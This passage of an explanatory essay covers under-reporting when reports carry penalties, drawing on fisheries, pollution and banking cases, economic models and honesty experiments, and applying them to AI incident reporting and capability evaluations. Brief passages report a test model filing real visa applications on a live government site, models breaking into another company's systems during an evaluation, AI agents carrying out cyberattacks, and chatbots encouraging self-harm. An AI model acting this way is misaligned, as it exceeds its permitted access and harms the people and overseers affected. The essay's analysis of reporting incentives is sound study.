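# Under-reporting of incidents and capability findings when reports carry penalties

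## What a falling count of reports can mean

Under-reporting is the gap between the number of events that happen and the number that reach an official record. It matters most in self-reporting systems, where the regulated party supplies the regulator's figures. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) defines self-reporting as parties reporting their own behaviour to an enforcement authority, and gives environmental and safety regulation as common settings. For the California Water Boards' *Self Monitoring Report*, for example, a facility with a permit takes its own samples, analyses them and fills in the form.

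Regulators rely on self-reports because they are cheap, and often because nobody else was there. A skipper knows what went overboard at night, and a software company knows what its model did during a test. When reporting carries a penalty, the number of reports can fall even though the events continue as before.

### One number, two unknowns

Call the number of reportable events that really happened the true count, N. Call the number that appear in the official record the reported count, R, and the share of true events that somebody reports the reporting rate, r. Then

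R = N × r.

Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports in one year, and suppose that 50 events happened, so that r was 80%. The next year could look like any of these:

| | True count N | Reporting rate r | Reported count R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Next year: half as many events | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Next year: half the reporting rate | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Next year: some of both | 40 | 50% | 20 |
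| Next year: twice the events, half the reporting rate | 100 | 40% | 40 |

The regulator has only the last column. A fall from 40 to 20 fits a real improvement, a collapse in reporting or a mixture, and a steady 40 can hide a doubling of events. (Luck is a weak explanation for the fall. If nothing had changed and the events were independent, 60 reports would split this unevenly between two years only once or twice in a hundred times.)

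Statisticians write the same identity with averages. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, describe a standard model in which the number of events varies randomly around an average and each event has some chance of being recorded. The average number of reports is the average number of events multiplied by that chance. Since the data contain only this product, reported counts alone can never rule out a reporting rate of 100%.

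Information about circumstances is of limited help. Brennan and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each setting, each with 50 observations in which one variable drove the events and another drove the reporting. However strong they made the effect on reporting, the 95% range of their estimates of it included zero, so an analyst with such data could not tell whether the variable raised or lowered reporting.

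A penalty is an even harder case because it plausibly affects both events and reporting. A fine for killing turtles gives skippers a reason to avoid turtles and to leave dead ones out of the log, and either response lowers R. The statistical model in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) cannot by itself distinguish variables that affect events from those that affect reporting. Brennan and colleagues relay two known remedies: find a variable that affects reporting but not events, or know in advance in which direction some variable moves reporting. A fine does not meet the first condition. Assuming that fines depress reporting would meet the second, but whether they do is what is in dispute.

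### Who writes the records

In a quota fishery, the law limits how much of a species a vessel, fleet or country may catch or land, so the catch has to be recorded. The captain or a crew member keeps a logbook of the gear, date, position and weight of each species. A second record is made when the fish come ashore. In Norway this is a sales note, which the buyer and the skipper both sign after weighing the catch. In much of the United States, the dealer who buys the fish files a report. Some vessels also carry an observer, a trained biologist who records the catch independently of the crew.

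Stig Gezelius did fieldwork aboard five Norwegian purse seiners (vessels that encircle a school of fish with a net) in 2003 and 2004. *Monitoring Fishing Mortality* (Gezelius, 2006) reports that the Norwegian Coast Guard routinely compares logbooks with sales notes. The comparison can expose a skipper who logs one weight at sea and signs for another ashore. It can't detect discards, meaning catch that the crew throws back, often dead, because the two documents still match when fish are neither logged nor landed.

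American records have the same gap. The U.S. National Bycatch Report's *Data Sources for Estimating Bycatch* (2011) explains that dealer reports typically contain nothing on bycatch, the animals crews catch unintentionally, and that dockside samplers examine only the fish the crew kept. Logbooks often have a space for bycatch, but the fisheries service considers under-reporting there a serious concern. Commercial fishers must by law report every marine mammal they injure or kill, but the service treats those reports as a minimum at best and leaves them out of its estimates. It trusts observers most, although they board only some vessels, vessel selection can be flawed, and crews may fish differently when a biologist is watching.

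AI developers' records are much newer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes an AI incident reporting system as one that lets companies, users, victims and others who know of an incident report it to institutions that oversee AI products. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed a common form with 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

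*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent example of such a report. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

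A capability evaluation, unlike an incident report, concerns what a model can do, whether or not it has ever done it outside a test. Evaluators set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and try to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. If they conclude that the model can do something dangerous, the developer's own policy or a law may require expensive safeguards. A low result is ambiguous in the same way as a falling count of reports, because it can come from a weak model or from weak elicitation.

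### How events drop out of the count

Epidemiologists separate two stages at which cases go missing. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* uses "under-ascertainment" for sick people who never see a doctor, and "under-reporting" for those who do, but whose case the doctor misclassifies or nobody passes on. For a regulated party it helps to divide the routes more finely:

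- Not looking. After OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation in the summer of 2026, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*.
- Not recording. A skipper lets a net of dead mackerel go in the dark, where they sink at once, and writes nothing down.
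- Reclassifying. A doctor enters a case under the wrong disease, and the count for the right one misses it.
- Reporting late. Anthropic's visa applications date from May and August, but a public tally drawn up in September would have contained none of them.
- Attributing the event to another place or category. A skipper who has used up the quota for one sea area could log the fish under the neighbouring one.
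- False entry. Norwegian fishermen used to deliver "the big hundred", a quantity of fish that the buyer got for free and that both parties left off the sales note. Where each vessel has its own quota, Gezelius explains, the skipper can ask for a better price on the official part of the catch and so earn more from the same quota.

A shortfall caused by late reports shrinks as those reports arrive. But *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) treats delay and under-reporting as separate problems. Its example is dengue in Brazil, where reporting is mandatory, yet even the final total may be far too low, partly because some patients never seek care.

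None of these routes, including false entry, requires a dishonest person. Purse seine crews estimate the weight of their catch from the volume in the tanks. When the load is large, they have to wait for the fish to sink, which takes about 24 hours for herring and takes time away from fishing. Skippers told Gezelius that their estimates had often been off by well over 10%. They believed criminal liability began at 10%, though he puts the real limit for purse seiners at around 15%. They were also largely unaware of the procedure that would protect them when a buyer's scales are wrong. Some knew which buyers gave a poor weight and, to avoid being accused of false reporting, falsified the logbook to match the scales where they were going to land.

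Vague or narrow definitions also keep incidents out of the count before anyone decides whether to report them. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident, reproduced by beSpacific, covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 20 unprocessed visa applications qualify. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the break-in at OpenAI's target, Hugging Face, did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. A company can therefore report every incident it is required to, and the state's count can still omit the best-known incident of the year.

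### Penalties on the event and penalties on silence

The event penalty, f, is everything a party loses because it reported an event. The concealment penalty, F, is everything it loses if somebody discovers an event that it did not report, and the detection probability, p, is the chance of that discovery. Raising f gives the party more reason to stay silent, and raising F gives it less unless p is close to zero. How large F must be to make reporting the better choice depends on both f and p.

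Norwegian fisheries law treats landing an illegal catch differently from hiding one. A skipper who lands an illegal catch loses its value, but he faces no punishment unless he was obviously careless, receives normal pay for the legal part and keeps his future quota intact. A skipper who hides one normally loses its value and pays a fine as well, and the authorities have sometimes suspended licences. The rule for landed catches is close to ideal in principle, since dumping the fish would earn nothing either, but unwanted fish still take up time and tank space, a small burden that no confiscation rule can remove. The skippers whom Gezelius interviewed thought that dumping carried very little risk of detection, and at the time of his study no case about dumping in the purse seine fisheries had reached court. Skippers therefore refrained from dumping mostly out of conscience, along with the custom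 of giving surplus fish to another boat in the expectation of a favour later.

Heavy penalties for failing to report can lead to false alarms. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and they face fines if they miss one. Takáts, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less and less suspicious, so the number of reports rises while the information they provide falls. The simple identity then no longer holds, because R includes false alarms on top of N × r, and a rising count is as hard to interpret as a falling one.

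The evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections raised the number of reports, notably when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressing banks to report more therefore does not have to produce a flood of uninformative reports, though inspections are a different instrument from the excessive fines in Takáts's model.

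Much of f isn't in any reporting statute. NOAA Fisheries' *Using Observer Data* explains that US managers may cap the number of marine mammals, sea turtles or seabirds that a fishery catches by accident, and may close the fishery early once it reaches the cap. One more reported turtle can end the season for a whole fleet. A Norwegian skipper who disputes a buyer's scales risks being known as a troublemaker and getting worse prices at auction. For AI developers, the obvious risks are lawsuits, delayed products and bad publicity. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. The suit concerns the attacks, not the reporting of them, but any company deciding whether to volunteer its next incident has presumably noticed. Companies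 may still disclose despite these risks. Anthropic disclosed its visa applications in the same month it filed for a stock-market listing, when bad press is expensive, though a company about to sell shares may also want its bad news out early.

### Getting at the true count

Nearly everything so far depends on N, which regulators seldom observe. A common shortcut is to assume a reporting rate, r, and divide the number of reports by it, as *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) describes for disease counts. Twenty reports imply 50 events if r is 40%, and 25 if r is 80%. The same paper shows that r generally can't be estimated from a series of reported cases alone, so the assumed rate has to come from another source.

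AI incident counts show that R and N can grow at very different rates. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. A public database built from news reports held two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The paper estimates from usage figures that the number of such conversations in the United States rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million. But the number of conversations in which users sought support with self-harm or suicidal thoughts tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell by almost half. The database count overstated the growth in harm and did not show that the rate had fallen.

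These estimates are rough. They rely on percentages that OpenAI published about its own product and that Mengesha and colleagues applied to all the other products. The defence is that a stable bias cancels out when one compares two years. That is fair for many purposes, but it fails when a penalty is introduced between the two years, because the penalty could change the bias.

Better evidence requires information about N that does not come from the party facing the penalty. Experimenters can set the true count themselves, but only with small stakes and in artificial settings. Elsewhere, researchers look for a record of the same events that the penalised party does not control, such as camera footage, an inspection or a victim's own report. These sources may be only partly independent. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors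 are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers, according to CalMatters. Other researchers reconstruct the total from documents kept for another purpose, which works only for events that left a trace in them. Where no second record exists, researchers can only search the reported numbers for patterns that honest counting would rarely produce. Such patterns can show that something is wrong with R, but they usually do not show how large N is.

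## Economic models of when a penalised party reports

Economic models of self-reporting start from a party that weighs only costs. Something reportable has happened, and the party knows it but the regulator does not. If the party reports, it loses the event penalty, f, for certain. If it stays silent, it loses the concealment penalty, F, with probability p and nothing otherwise, which comes to p × F on average. It therefore reports when

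f < p × F.

Kaplow and Shavell use this rule and assume that a party reports if the two sides are equal. If the law treats a discovered event just like a reported one, F equals f, and silence carries the lower expected penalty unless discovery is certain. A surcharge for concealment can reverse that, but with a 5% chance of discovery, it must exceed 19 times the event penalty.

### How a higher fine empties the record

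Suppose that F is $1,000,000, p is 5%, and 200 events happen in a year. Silence then costs $50,000 per event on average. At an event penalty of $40,000, parties report all 200 events. If the regulator raises the penalty to $100,000, they report none, and only the ten or so events (5%) that somebody else discovers come to light.

Recorded events have fallen by 95%, but the expected cost of an event to the party responsible has risen only from $40,000 to $50,000, because staying silent caps it. This gives parties slightly more reason to prevent events, but it is very unlikely to have cut them by 95% on its own. Raising the event penalty further, to $500,000, would have no effect, because nobody pays it.

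Cutting inspections can also reduce the number of recorded events. If p drops to 3%, staying silent costs $30,000 on average, which is less than the old $40,000 penalty for reporting, and the number of recorded events falls from 200 to about six. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998) describes a related paradox in pollution control. Agencies count a firm as compliant until they establish otherwise, so published compliance is likely to rise as inspections become less intense. The paper cites a 1979 study by Congress's audit office, which found that only 3% of the sources that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed as compliant with air standards actually were.

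The sudden collapse comes from giving every party the same p. In practice a skipper far offshore at night runs less risk than one within sight of a patrol boat, and each of them may know it. Let p vary evenly between 0 and 20% across parties that have equally many events, and keep F at $1,000,000. Each party then reports if its own p is above f ÷ F:

| Event penalty f | Share of events reported | Share in the record, including discoveries | Average expected cost of an event |
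|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 90% | 90.1% | $19,000 |
| $40,000 | 80% | 80.4% | $36,000 |
| $100,000 | 50% | 52.5% | $75,000 |
| $160,000 | 20% | 26.4% | $96,000 |
| $200,000 | 0% | 10% | $100,000 |

The number of reports now falls gradually as the penalty rises, much as it would if parties were taking more care. The decline is more gradual when p varies more between parties. If most have a p close to 5%, reports again drop suddenly.

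The first events to go unreported are those that outsiders are least likely to discover, so using the average p to correct the count underestimates how many events were hidden. At a penalty of $100,000, parties keep quiet about 100 of the 200 events, and inspectors find about five of those. An analyst who knows that p averages 10% across all parties would divide five by 10% and conclude that parties had hidden 50 events, half the real number. This estimate is too low because the parties that stay silent are those with a low p, averaging only 5%.

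A party's beliefs about p also matter. Kaplow and Shavell list mistaken beliefs among the reasons people fail to report. Some people underestimate the chance of detection or the size of the sanction, and a firm may not know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

### Lower fines for those who confess

Kaplow and Shavell asked how an authority should set the two penalties. In their basic model, people are risk-neutral and differ in how much they gain from a harmful act. The authority examines a fraction p of them, and each examination costs money and always reveals the truth. The penalty F cannot exceed a person's wealth.

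Without self-reporting, anyone who commits the act expects to lose p × F. The authority can instead offer a certain fine of that amount, $50,000 in the example, to anyone who confesses. The expected penalty is unchanged, so the same people commit the act, but all of them now report it. Enforcement costs less because the authority only has to examine those who reported nothing. In the notation of the previous section, r is 100% and R equals N.

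The scheme also replaces a gamble with a known fine, which people who dislike risk prefer, and the threat of prison can make people confess without anyone serving a sentence. But if examinations can be wrong, everyone the authority punishes for concealment is innocent, because all the guilty have confessed.

A party could also report a small event to cover up a large one. Kaplow and Shavell therefore extend the model to acts of different severity and find that the authority should examine a higher share of people who report minor acts than of those who report serious ones. If the fine for the worst act is $50,000 and the most anyone can lose is $1,000,000, their formula gives an examination rate of 5% for people who report nothing, about 3% for those who report an act with a $20,000 fine, and zero for those who report the worst act. An agency that inspects whoever reported the most serious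 event is doing the opposite, though it may have other reasons to visit, such as limiting the damage.

The cost of collecting payments can cancel out the savings from self-reporting, because the authority collects a payment for every event instead of only for the few it would otherwise discover. When p is 5%, self-reporting saves money only if an examination costs more than 19 times as much as collecting a payment.

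The harder practical problem is the size of the discount. If p is 5%, a party that confesses should pay 95% less than one that the authority catches, and few legislatures would want to defend that. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even where a party that stays silent is far from certain to be punished.

A discount on the fine also cannot remove the other costs in f. If lawsuits and bad publicity cost a reporting company $60,000 and silence costs it $50,000, it will not report even if the fine is zero. The authority would have to pay for reports, which the model excludes, or raise p or F. Raising F also has limits. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) describes corporations that put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, so that a court can take little.

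Malik's 1993 model, developed independently, gave less clear-cut results. As Heyes describes it, pollution is partly random, monitoring is inaccurate, and audits and sanctions both cost money. When firms must report, the regulator audits them less often but punishes them more often. Whether mandatory reporting is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of audits and sanctions, the accuracy of monitoring and how much abatement the regulator wants. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model avoids this trade-off by assuming that fines cost nothing to impose.

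The number of reportable events also depends on where the law sets the limit. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled a firm that chooses both how much to pollute and how much to report. Heyes notes that in this model, if the fine rises in proportion to the excess over the limit, the limit does not affect how much the firm actually pollutes. A stricter limit doesn't change what the firm pays for one more tonne, so the firm pollutes as much as before and has a larger violation to report or hide.

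### When a report leads to a repair

In the models so far, the harm is over by the time the party decides whether to report, but in *Truth or Consequences* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) it may continue. The paper tries to explain why a surprisingly large fraction of firms meet emission standards even though the expected penalties for violating them are low. Livernois and McKenna added a duty to report and a regulator with the power to enforce compliance, and found that, under what they call plausible conditions, lower fines for violations lead to higher compliance. The cheapest way to enforce a given level of total pollution is then to set the fine for violations at zero.

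Heyes explains the mechanism with a machine that cleans a factory's emissions and sometimes gets unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A firm that reports the fault must pay any fine and plug the machine back in, which also costs money. If the fine is heavy, the firm doesn't report the fault and leaves the machine off.

As a hypothetical example of how large the effect could be, suppose that each month 1% of working machines fail, and inspectors find 5% of the broken ones and have them repaired. If firms report and repair every fault promptly, about 1% of machines are out of order at any time. If firms stay silent, the share settles at about 17%.

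In this model, the concealment penalty F deters violations as well as concealment, even when the fine for a reported violation is zero. A firm that unplugs its machine must either report it and plug the machine back in, or keep quiet and risk F.

The argument depends on a report leading to a repair. It suits oil spills, another of Heyes's examples, where a captain who fears a heavy penalty may not report the spill, which delays the clean-up. It is much less convincing for a dead turtle, because a report can't undo the death, and a skipper who can report every one without penalty has less reason to avoid killing the next. In such cases the regulator has to give up some deterrence to get better information.

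### Inspection history as part of the penalty

Regulators and firms usually meet more than once, and what a regulator discovers now can affect how it treats a firm later. Heyes cites figures from Connecticut, where the state issued notices for about 800 air pollution violations in an average year but imposed penalties, averaging $221, in only 21 cases. Firms nevertheless complied most of the time.

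In Harrington's 1988 explanation, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. In the simplest version, it never fines a firm in the lenient group, but moves it to the strict group if an inspection finds a violation. The firm then faces the maximum fine for violations until an inspection finds it compliant. Firms in the strict group comply, partly to avoid the fine and partly to return to the lenient group, so the regulator can get substantial compliance without ever collecting a fine.

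Economists have since adapted the idea to quotas, in a model where the law caps fines and the inspection budget is fixed. If a vessel catches more than its quota and reports the excess, it pays a reduced fine and stays in a group that inspectors rarely visit. If inspectors find an unreported excess, the vessel pays the full fine and spends a set time in a group that they visit often.

The threat of being placed in that second group makes parties willing to report at higher penalties. If time in that group costs a party L, it reports when f < p × (F + L). With F at $1,000,000 and p at 5%, as in the original example, and L at another $1,000,000, the regulator can charge almost $100,000 for a reported event, instead of $50,000, before parties stop reporting.

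In the quota model, this flexibility lets the regulator hold the total catch to targets that ordinary enforcement could not reach. All vessels that report pay the same price per extra tonne, so those with the lowest costs do the additional fishing. The regulator may also spend less on inspections.

The scheme is weakest with the most productive vessels, since they gain the most from unreported fish. If many vessels end up in the strict group, they use up inspections that the lenient group needs. The scheme also depends on inspectors finding the excess catch, which they can't do once the crew has dumped it at sea. When economists proposed the scheme in 2014, no fishery had made differentiated inspection a formal part of enforcement, though inspectors in some fisheries already targeted vessels with bad records.

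In a laboratory experiment, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had participants move between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, which they could explain with a simple model of people who optimise imperfectly. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describe a similar approach by the EPA, which enforces air pollution rules by imposing high fines on repeat offenders and designating them high priority violators.

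Neither test concerns reporting as such, and the effect of escalation on reporting depends crucially on whether a report counts against the party that makes it. In the quota model, a vessel that reports keeps its good standing. If an agency instead counts a reported event as a strike against the firm, the burden of stricter treatment becomes part of f, and escalation can discourage the reports it was meant to encourage.

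### Whether to look at all

A party can only report or hide what it knows, and it often decides how much to know. Take a company that could test a product for a dangerous fault. It must report a bad result, and for the moment assume that it cannot hide one. Let V be the average value of knowing the result, c the cost of the test and q the probability that the result is bad. The company tests only when

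V − c > q × f.

Say the test costs $20,000, the chance of a bad result is 10%, and knowing is worth $100,000 on average because the company can fix a fault early. Leaving penalties aside, the test is worth $80,000. With an event penalty of $500,000, the company expects to lose $50,000 by testing, so it goes ahead. With a penalty of $1,000,000 it expects to lose $100,000, and it doesn't test. If 100 such companies face the higher penalty, the number of reports goes from about ten to zero. The ten faults are still there, and nobody has concealed anything. (An AI developer deciding whether to run an evaluation for dangerous capabilities may face a similar sum.)

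A company that can hide a bad result has more reason to test. With the event penalty still at $1,000,000, p still at 5% and a concealment penalty of $10,000,000, hiding a bad result costs $500,000 on average, which is less than reporting it would cost. The expected loss from testing is therefore only $50,000, so the company tests and hides any bad result. If the legislature triples the concealment penalty, hiding costs $1,500,000 on average, and any company with a bad result would report it. But the expected loss from testing rises to $100,000, so no company tests. The regulator receives no reports in either case. The higher penalty may well be worse, because a company that finds a fault and hides it can at least fix it.

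Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found the same tension in a model of product safety. Firms learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep silent about unfavourable findings, so voluntary disclosure could leave society better off than mandatory disclosure. The result also holds if firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the two rules are equivalent because consumers no longer need to know the risk. In the testing condition, liability for harm raises V because a firm must pay for the harm a fault causes even if it did not know about the fault.

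However, more testing is not always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, separates information that can raise the value of a thing from foreknowledge, which only lets one side learn its value sooner. Sellers who are allowed to stay silent have too strong an incentive to investigate, because they can use good news to raise the price and withhold bad news. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent seller, since the seller may not have investigated. Shavell concludes that the law should require sellers to disclose. Buyers may need to be free to stay silent, because otherwise they would not bother to acquire socially useful information.

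Shavell's conclusion about sellers assumes that seller and buyer know equally much before anyone investigates, an assumption that *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) states explicitly. Sellers often know more than buyers at that stage, and mandatory disclosure then no longer produces the ideal outcome. A regulated company usually has this kind of advance knowledge. It has a fair idea of which test would produce bad news and can skip it.

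Penalties can also fail when the money goes to the other party in the deal. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of getting caught rises, the reverse of what the basic reporting condition implies. This is probably because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation later. The basic condition is more reliable for fines that go to the state.

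The EPA's Audit Policy reduces fines for firms that find violations themselves, disclose them promptly and correct them. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that firms disclosed under the policy with those that the agency found through standard enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor and were more likely to be reporting violations. This roughly fits the models' predictions if serious findings bring large costs that the policy does not remove, although firms may also just commit many small violations. Other schemes go further and promise immunity.

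### Honest reporters, insiders and hidden events

The party in these models lies whenever lying leaves it better off. Heyes calls such a party a "rational liar" and cites evidence against this assumption: when economists estimate how reporting depends on enforcement, their equations usually predict some reporting even with no enforcement. Experiments also find that some people report honestly even when it leaves them worse off.

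In the first example, the record shrinks less if some parties are honest. Suppose that 30% of the 200 events happen to parties that always report. At an event penalty of $100,000, they report 60 events, the other parties report none, and outsiders discover about seven of the remaining 140. The record falls by two thirds instead of 95%. But the honest parties pay $100,000 per event, twice the average cost of staying silent, and a league table of reported events would put them at the bottom. They probably would not stay honest for long under these conditions. Heyes also relays the economist Bruno Frey's argument that people become less willing to do something voluntarily when the authorities try harder to force them.

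Within an organisation, the person who knows about an event is often not the one who would be punished for hiding it. A plant manager may lose a bonus or a job by telling head office today, while the penalty for concealment would fall on shareholders years later, perhaps after the manager has left. Reporting would then benefit the company but not the manager. Heyes notes that penalising shareholders works only if they can influence what employees do. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, observe that schemes for companies that report themselves often shield the employees involved too. Schemes for employees who report on their own are rare, and they have no systematic approach to how the company is punished.

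Potential whistleblowers also raise p, especially for events that many people know about. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of talking, a secret gets out with a probability of about 5% when five people know it and about 39% when 50 do. With F at $1,000,000, the expected cost of silence is about $49,000 in the first case and $395,000 in the second. At an event penalty of $100,000, the company therefore reports the event only when the larger group knows about it. These figures are only illustrative because real employees influence each other, but reported events should still skew towards those that many people know about.

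Parties can also spend money to lower p. Heyes describes factories that could add clean "sanitized areas" for inspectors, or buy surrounding land to keep the agency's remote sensors at a distance. In his model of such investments, more frequent inspections or stiffer penalties can worsen a firm's environmental performance because they make hiding more worthwhile. More thorough inspections instead push firms towards plants that are easier to inspect. An agency with a fixed budget might therefore do better with fewer, more thorough inspections.

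All of these models leave out what happens after a report, but regulators use the reported count to set the next rule. *A Simple Empirical Model Of Data Fouling In Marine Fisheries*, by Wernerheim and Haedrich (2005), concerns the gap between the fish that crews kill and the fish they land and report. Unreported kills can make a stock look healthier than it is, and managers then set the quota too high. A skipper who leaves dead fish out of the log avoids a penalty this year and may help the whole fleet get a larger quota next year, until the stock declines.

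## Experiments on honest reporting

Experimenters can study under-reporting without having a true count of incidents. They can design the task so that they know what honest reports would look like, or measure the same events a second time. They can also randomly assign people to different working conditions.

Random assignment makes groups alike except for chance differences, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If their reports then differ by more than chance would explain, the conditions caused the difference. But random assignment doesn't show which condition mattered when several were changed together, or whether other people would respond the same way when more is at stake. None of the experiments below randomly varied the event penalty. The researchers varied who seemed to be asking, who paid for the report or who filled it in, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a fine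 affects reporting.

### Coin tosses by post

The European Union's ban on throwing unwanted catch back into the sea depended on fishermen's honesty, because the EU did not increase monitoring. *Truth-telling and the regulator* (Drupp, Khadjavi and Quaas, 2019) tested that honesty among German commercial fishermen. In December 2015, a fisheries research institute mailed the study's letters to all 896 of them. Each letter had a one-euro coin attached and instructions to toss it four times and write down the number of tails. Fishermen received €5 for each tail they reported, so anyone who reported four got €20 regardless of the actual result.

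Nobody could check the answers. The detection probability was zero, and a party that weighs only costs would always have claimed four tails.

A single report can't prove a lie, because one honest person in 16 will toss four tails. But honest reports from a large group should average close to 2 tails, with about 31% of people claiming three or four. The 120 fishermen who reported their tosses averaged 2.46, and 53% claimed three or four. The chance of an honest group that size averaging so high is less than one in a million.

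Leaving luck aside, the same figures give rough limits on how many fishermen lied. At least 22% must have exaggerated to raise the share claiming three or four tails from 31% to 53%. No more than 46% exaggerated, unless some understated their result, because each exaggeration adds at least one tail and the average excess was 0.46 tails.

Only about 11% of the fishermen claimed the maximum of four tails, not far above the 6% expected by chance, while 43% claimed three, compared with an expected 25%. Drupp and colleagues suggest that fishermen may behave similarly at work, for example by declaring only part of their bycatch.

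The researchers varied the letterhead. One version carried only the logos of their institutions, another added the EU flag, and a third had the flag and a statement that the European Commission had funded the research. Almost half the fishermen gave the EU the lowest score for trust on a nine-point scale. The researchers therefore expected the flag to make the fishermen feel less guilty about lying, and the funding statement to reduce their guilt further.

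| Letterhead | Fishermen | Average tails reported | Claimed four tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, expected | – | 2.00 | 6% |
| Institutions' logos only | 42 | 2.38 | 5% |
| EU flag | 36 | 2.64 | 17% |
| EU flag and funding statement | 42 | 2.38 | 12% |

The flag group's average is higher by 0.26, but luck would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five (p = 0.19). The contrast in claims of four tails looks sharper, but it is only six people against two. When the researchers adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, the flag had a clearly significant effect in two of three versions of the analysis, but those two exclude more than half the fishermen because they skipped a question. The letter with the funding statement should have produced the most lying, but it produced no more than the plain one. Drupp and colleagues call their central result "only borderline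 significant", which seems fair.

Only 15% of the fishermen replied, which could have skewed the comparison. If honest fishermen were more likely to throw away a letter with the EU flag on it, the flag group would look less honest even if the flag hadn't changed anyone's answer. Among those who replied, 16% of the flag group left out the coin tosses, against 7% of the group with the plain letterhead. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in who replied as an explanation for the result.

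In 2019 they repeated the task online with 1,200 British people who had voted to leave the EU, at £1 per tail. They calculated from the fishermen's results that 173 people per group would be enough, and recruited about 400. The flag group again reported slightly more tails, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27 on a one-sided test). When they left out the fastest and slowest tenth of participants, as they had planned, they found weak support for an effect (p = 0.09). In that reduced sample, a header that mentioned public research funds but not the EU raised the reports about as much as the flag did, so dislike of the EU may have contributed little to the increase.

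The online experiment had 400 people per group, so an effect as large as the one among the fishermen should almost certainly have shown up. The online participants may have paid less attention, but the claim that people lie more to a regulator they dislike remains unproven. There is far stronger evidence that the fishermen exaggerated, but by much less than they could have.

The researchers also gave the plain letter to 50 business and economics students in Kiel. The 44 who took part averaged 3.14 tails, so they exaggerated about three times as much as fishermen who received the same letter. The students also trusted the EU far more than the fishermen did. A study using only students, the usual subjects of such experiments, would have badly underestimated the fishermen's honesty.

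Coin-toss results may be relevant to record-keeping such as logbooks, since there are hints that people who cheated on the toss also cheated on another task. The same letter paid participants for tearing a sheet of paper into pieces, and the researchers weighed the scraps to see who had probably added paper of their own. The senders of the ten heaviest envelopes reported an average of 3.00 tails, against 2.41 for everyone else (p = 0.06).

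The low stakes are a bigger worry. A fisherman could gain at most €20 by lying, and he decided alone, with no lawyer advising silence and no manager whose bonus depended on the answer. Drupp and colleagues cite an analysis of many such experiments in which people did not seem to lie more when the stakes were higher, but experimenters can hardly create stakes as high as the closure of a fishery.

### Auditors in Gujarat

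Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat face serious penalties for polluting. The state's pollution board can order a utility to disconnect a plant that pollutes too much, and it did so to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a change in how it gets its information.

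Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat must have an outside firm measure their pollution in three seasons each year and send the results to the board. These reports are third-party audits rather than self-reports, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably never took the samples.

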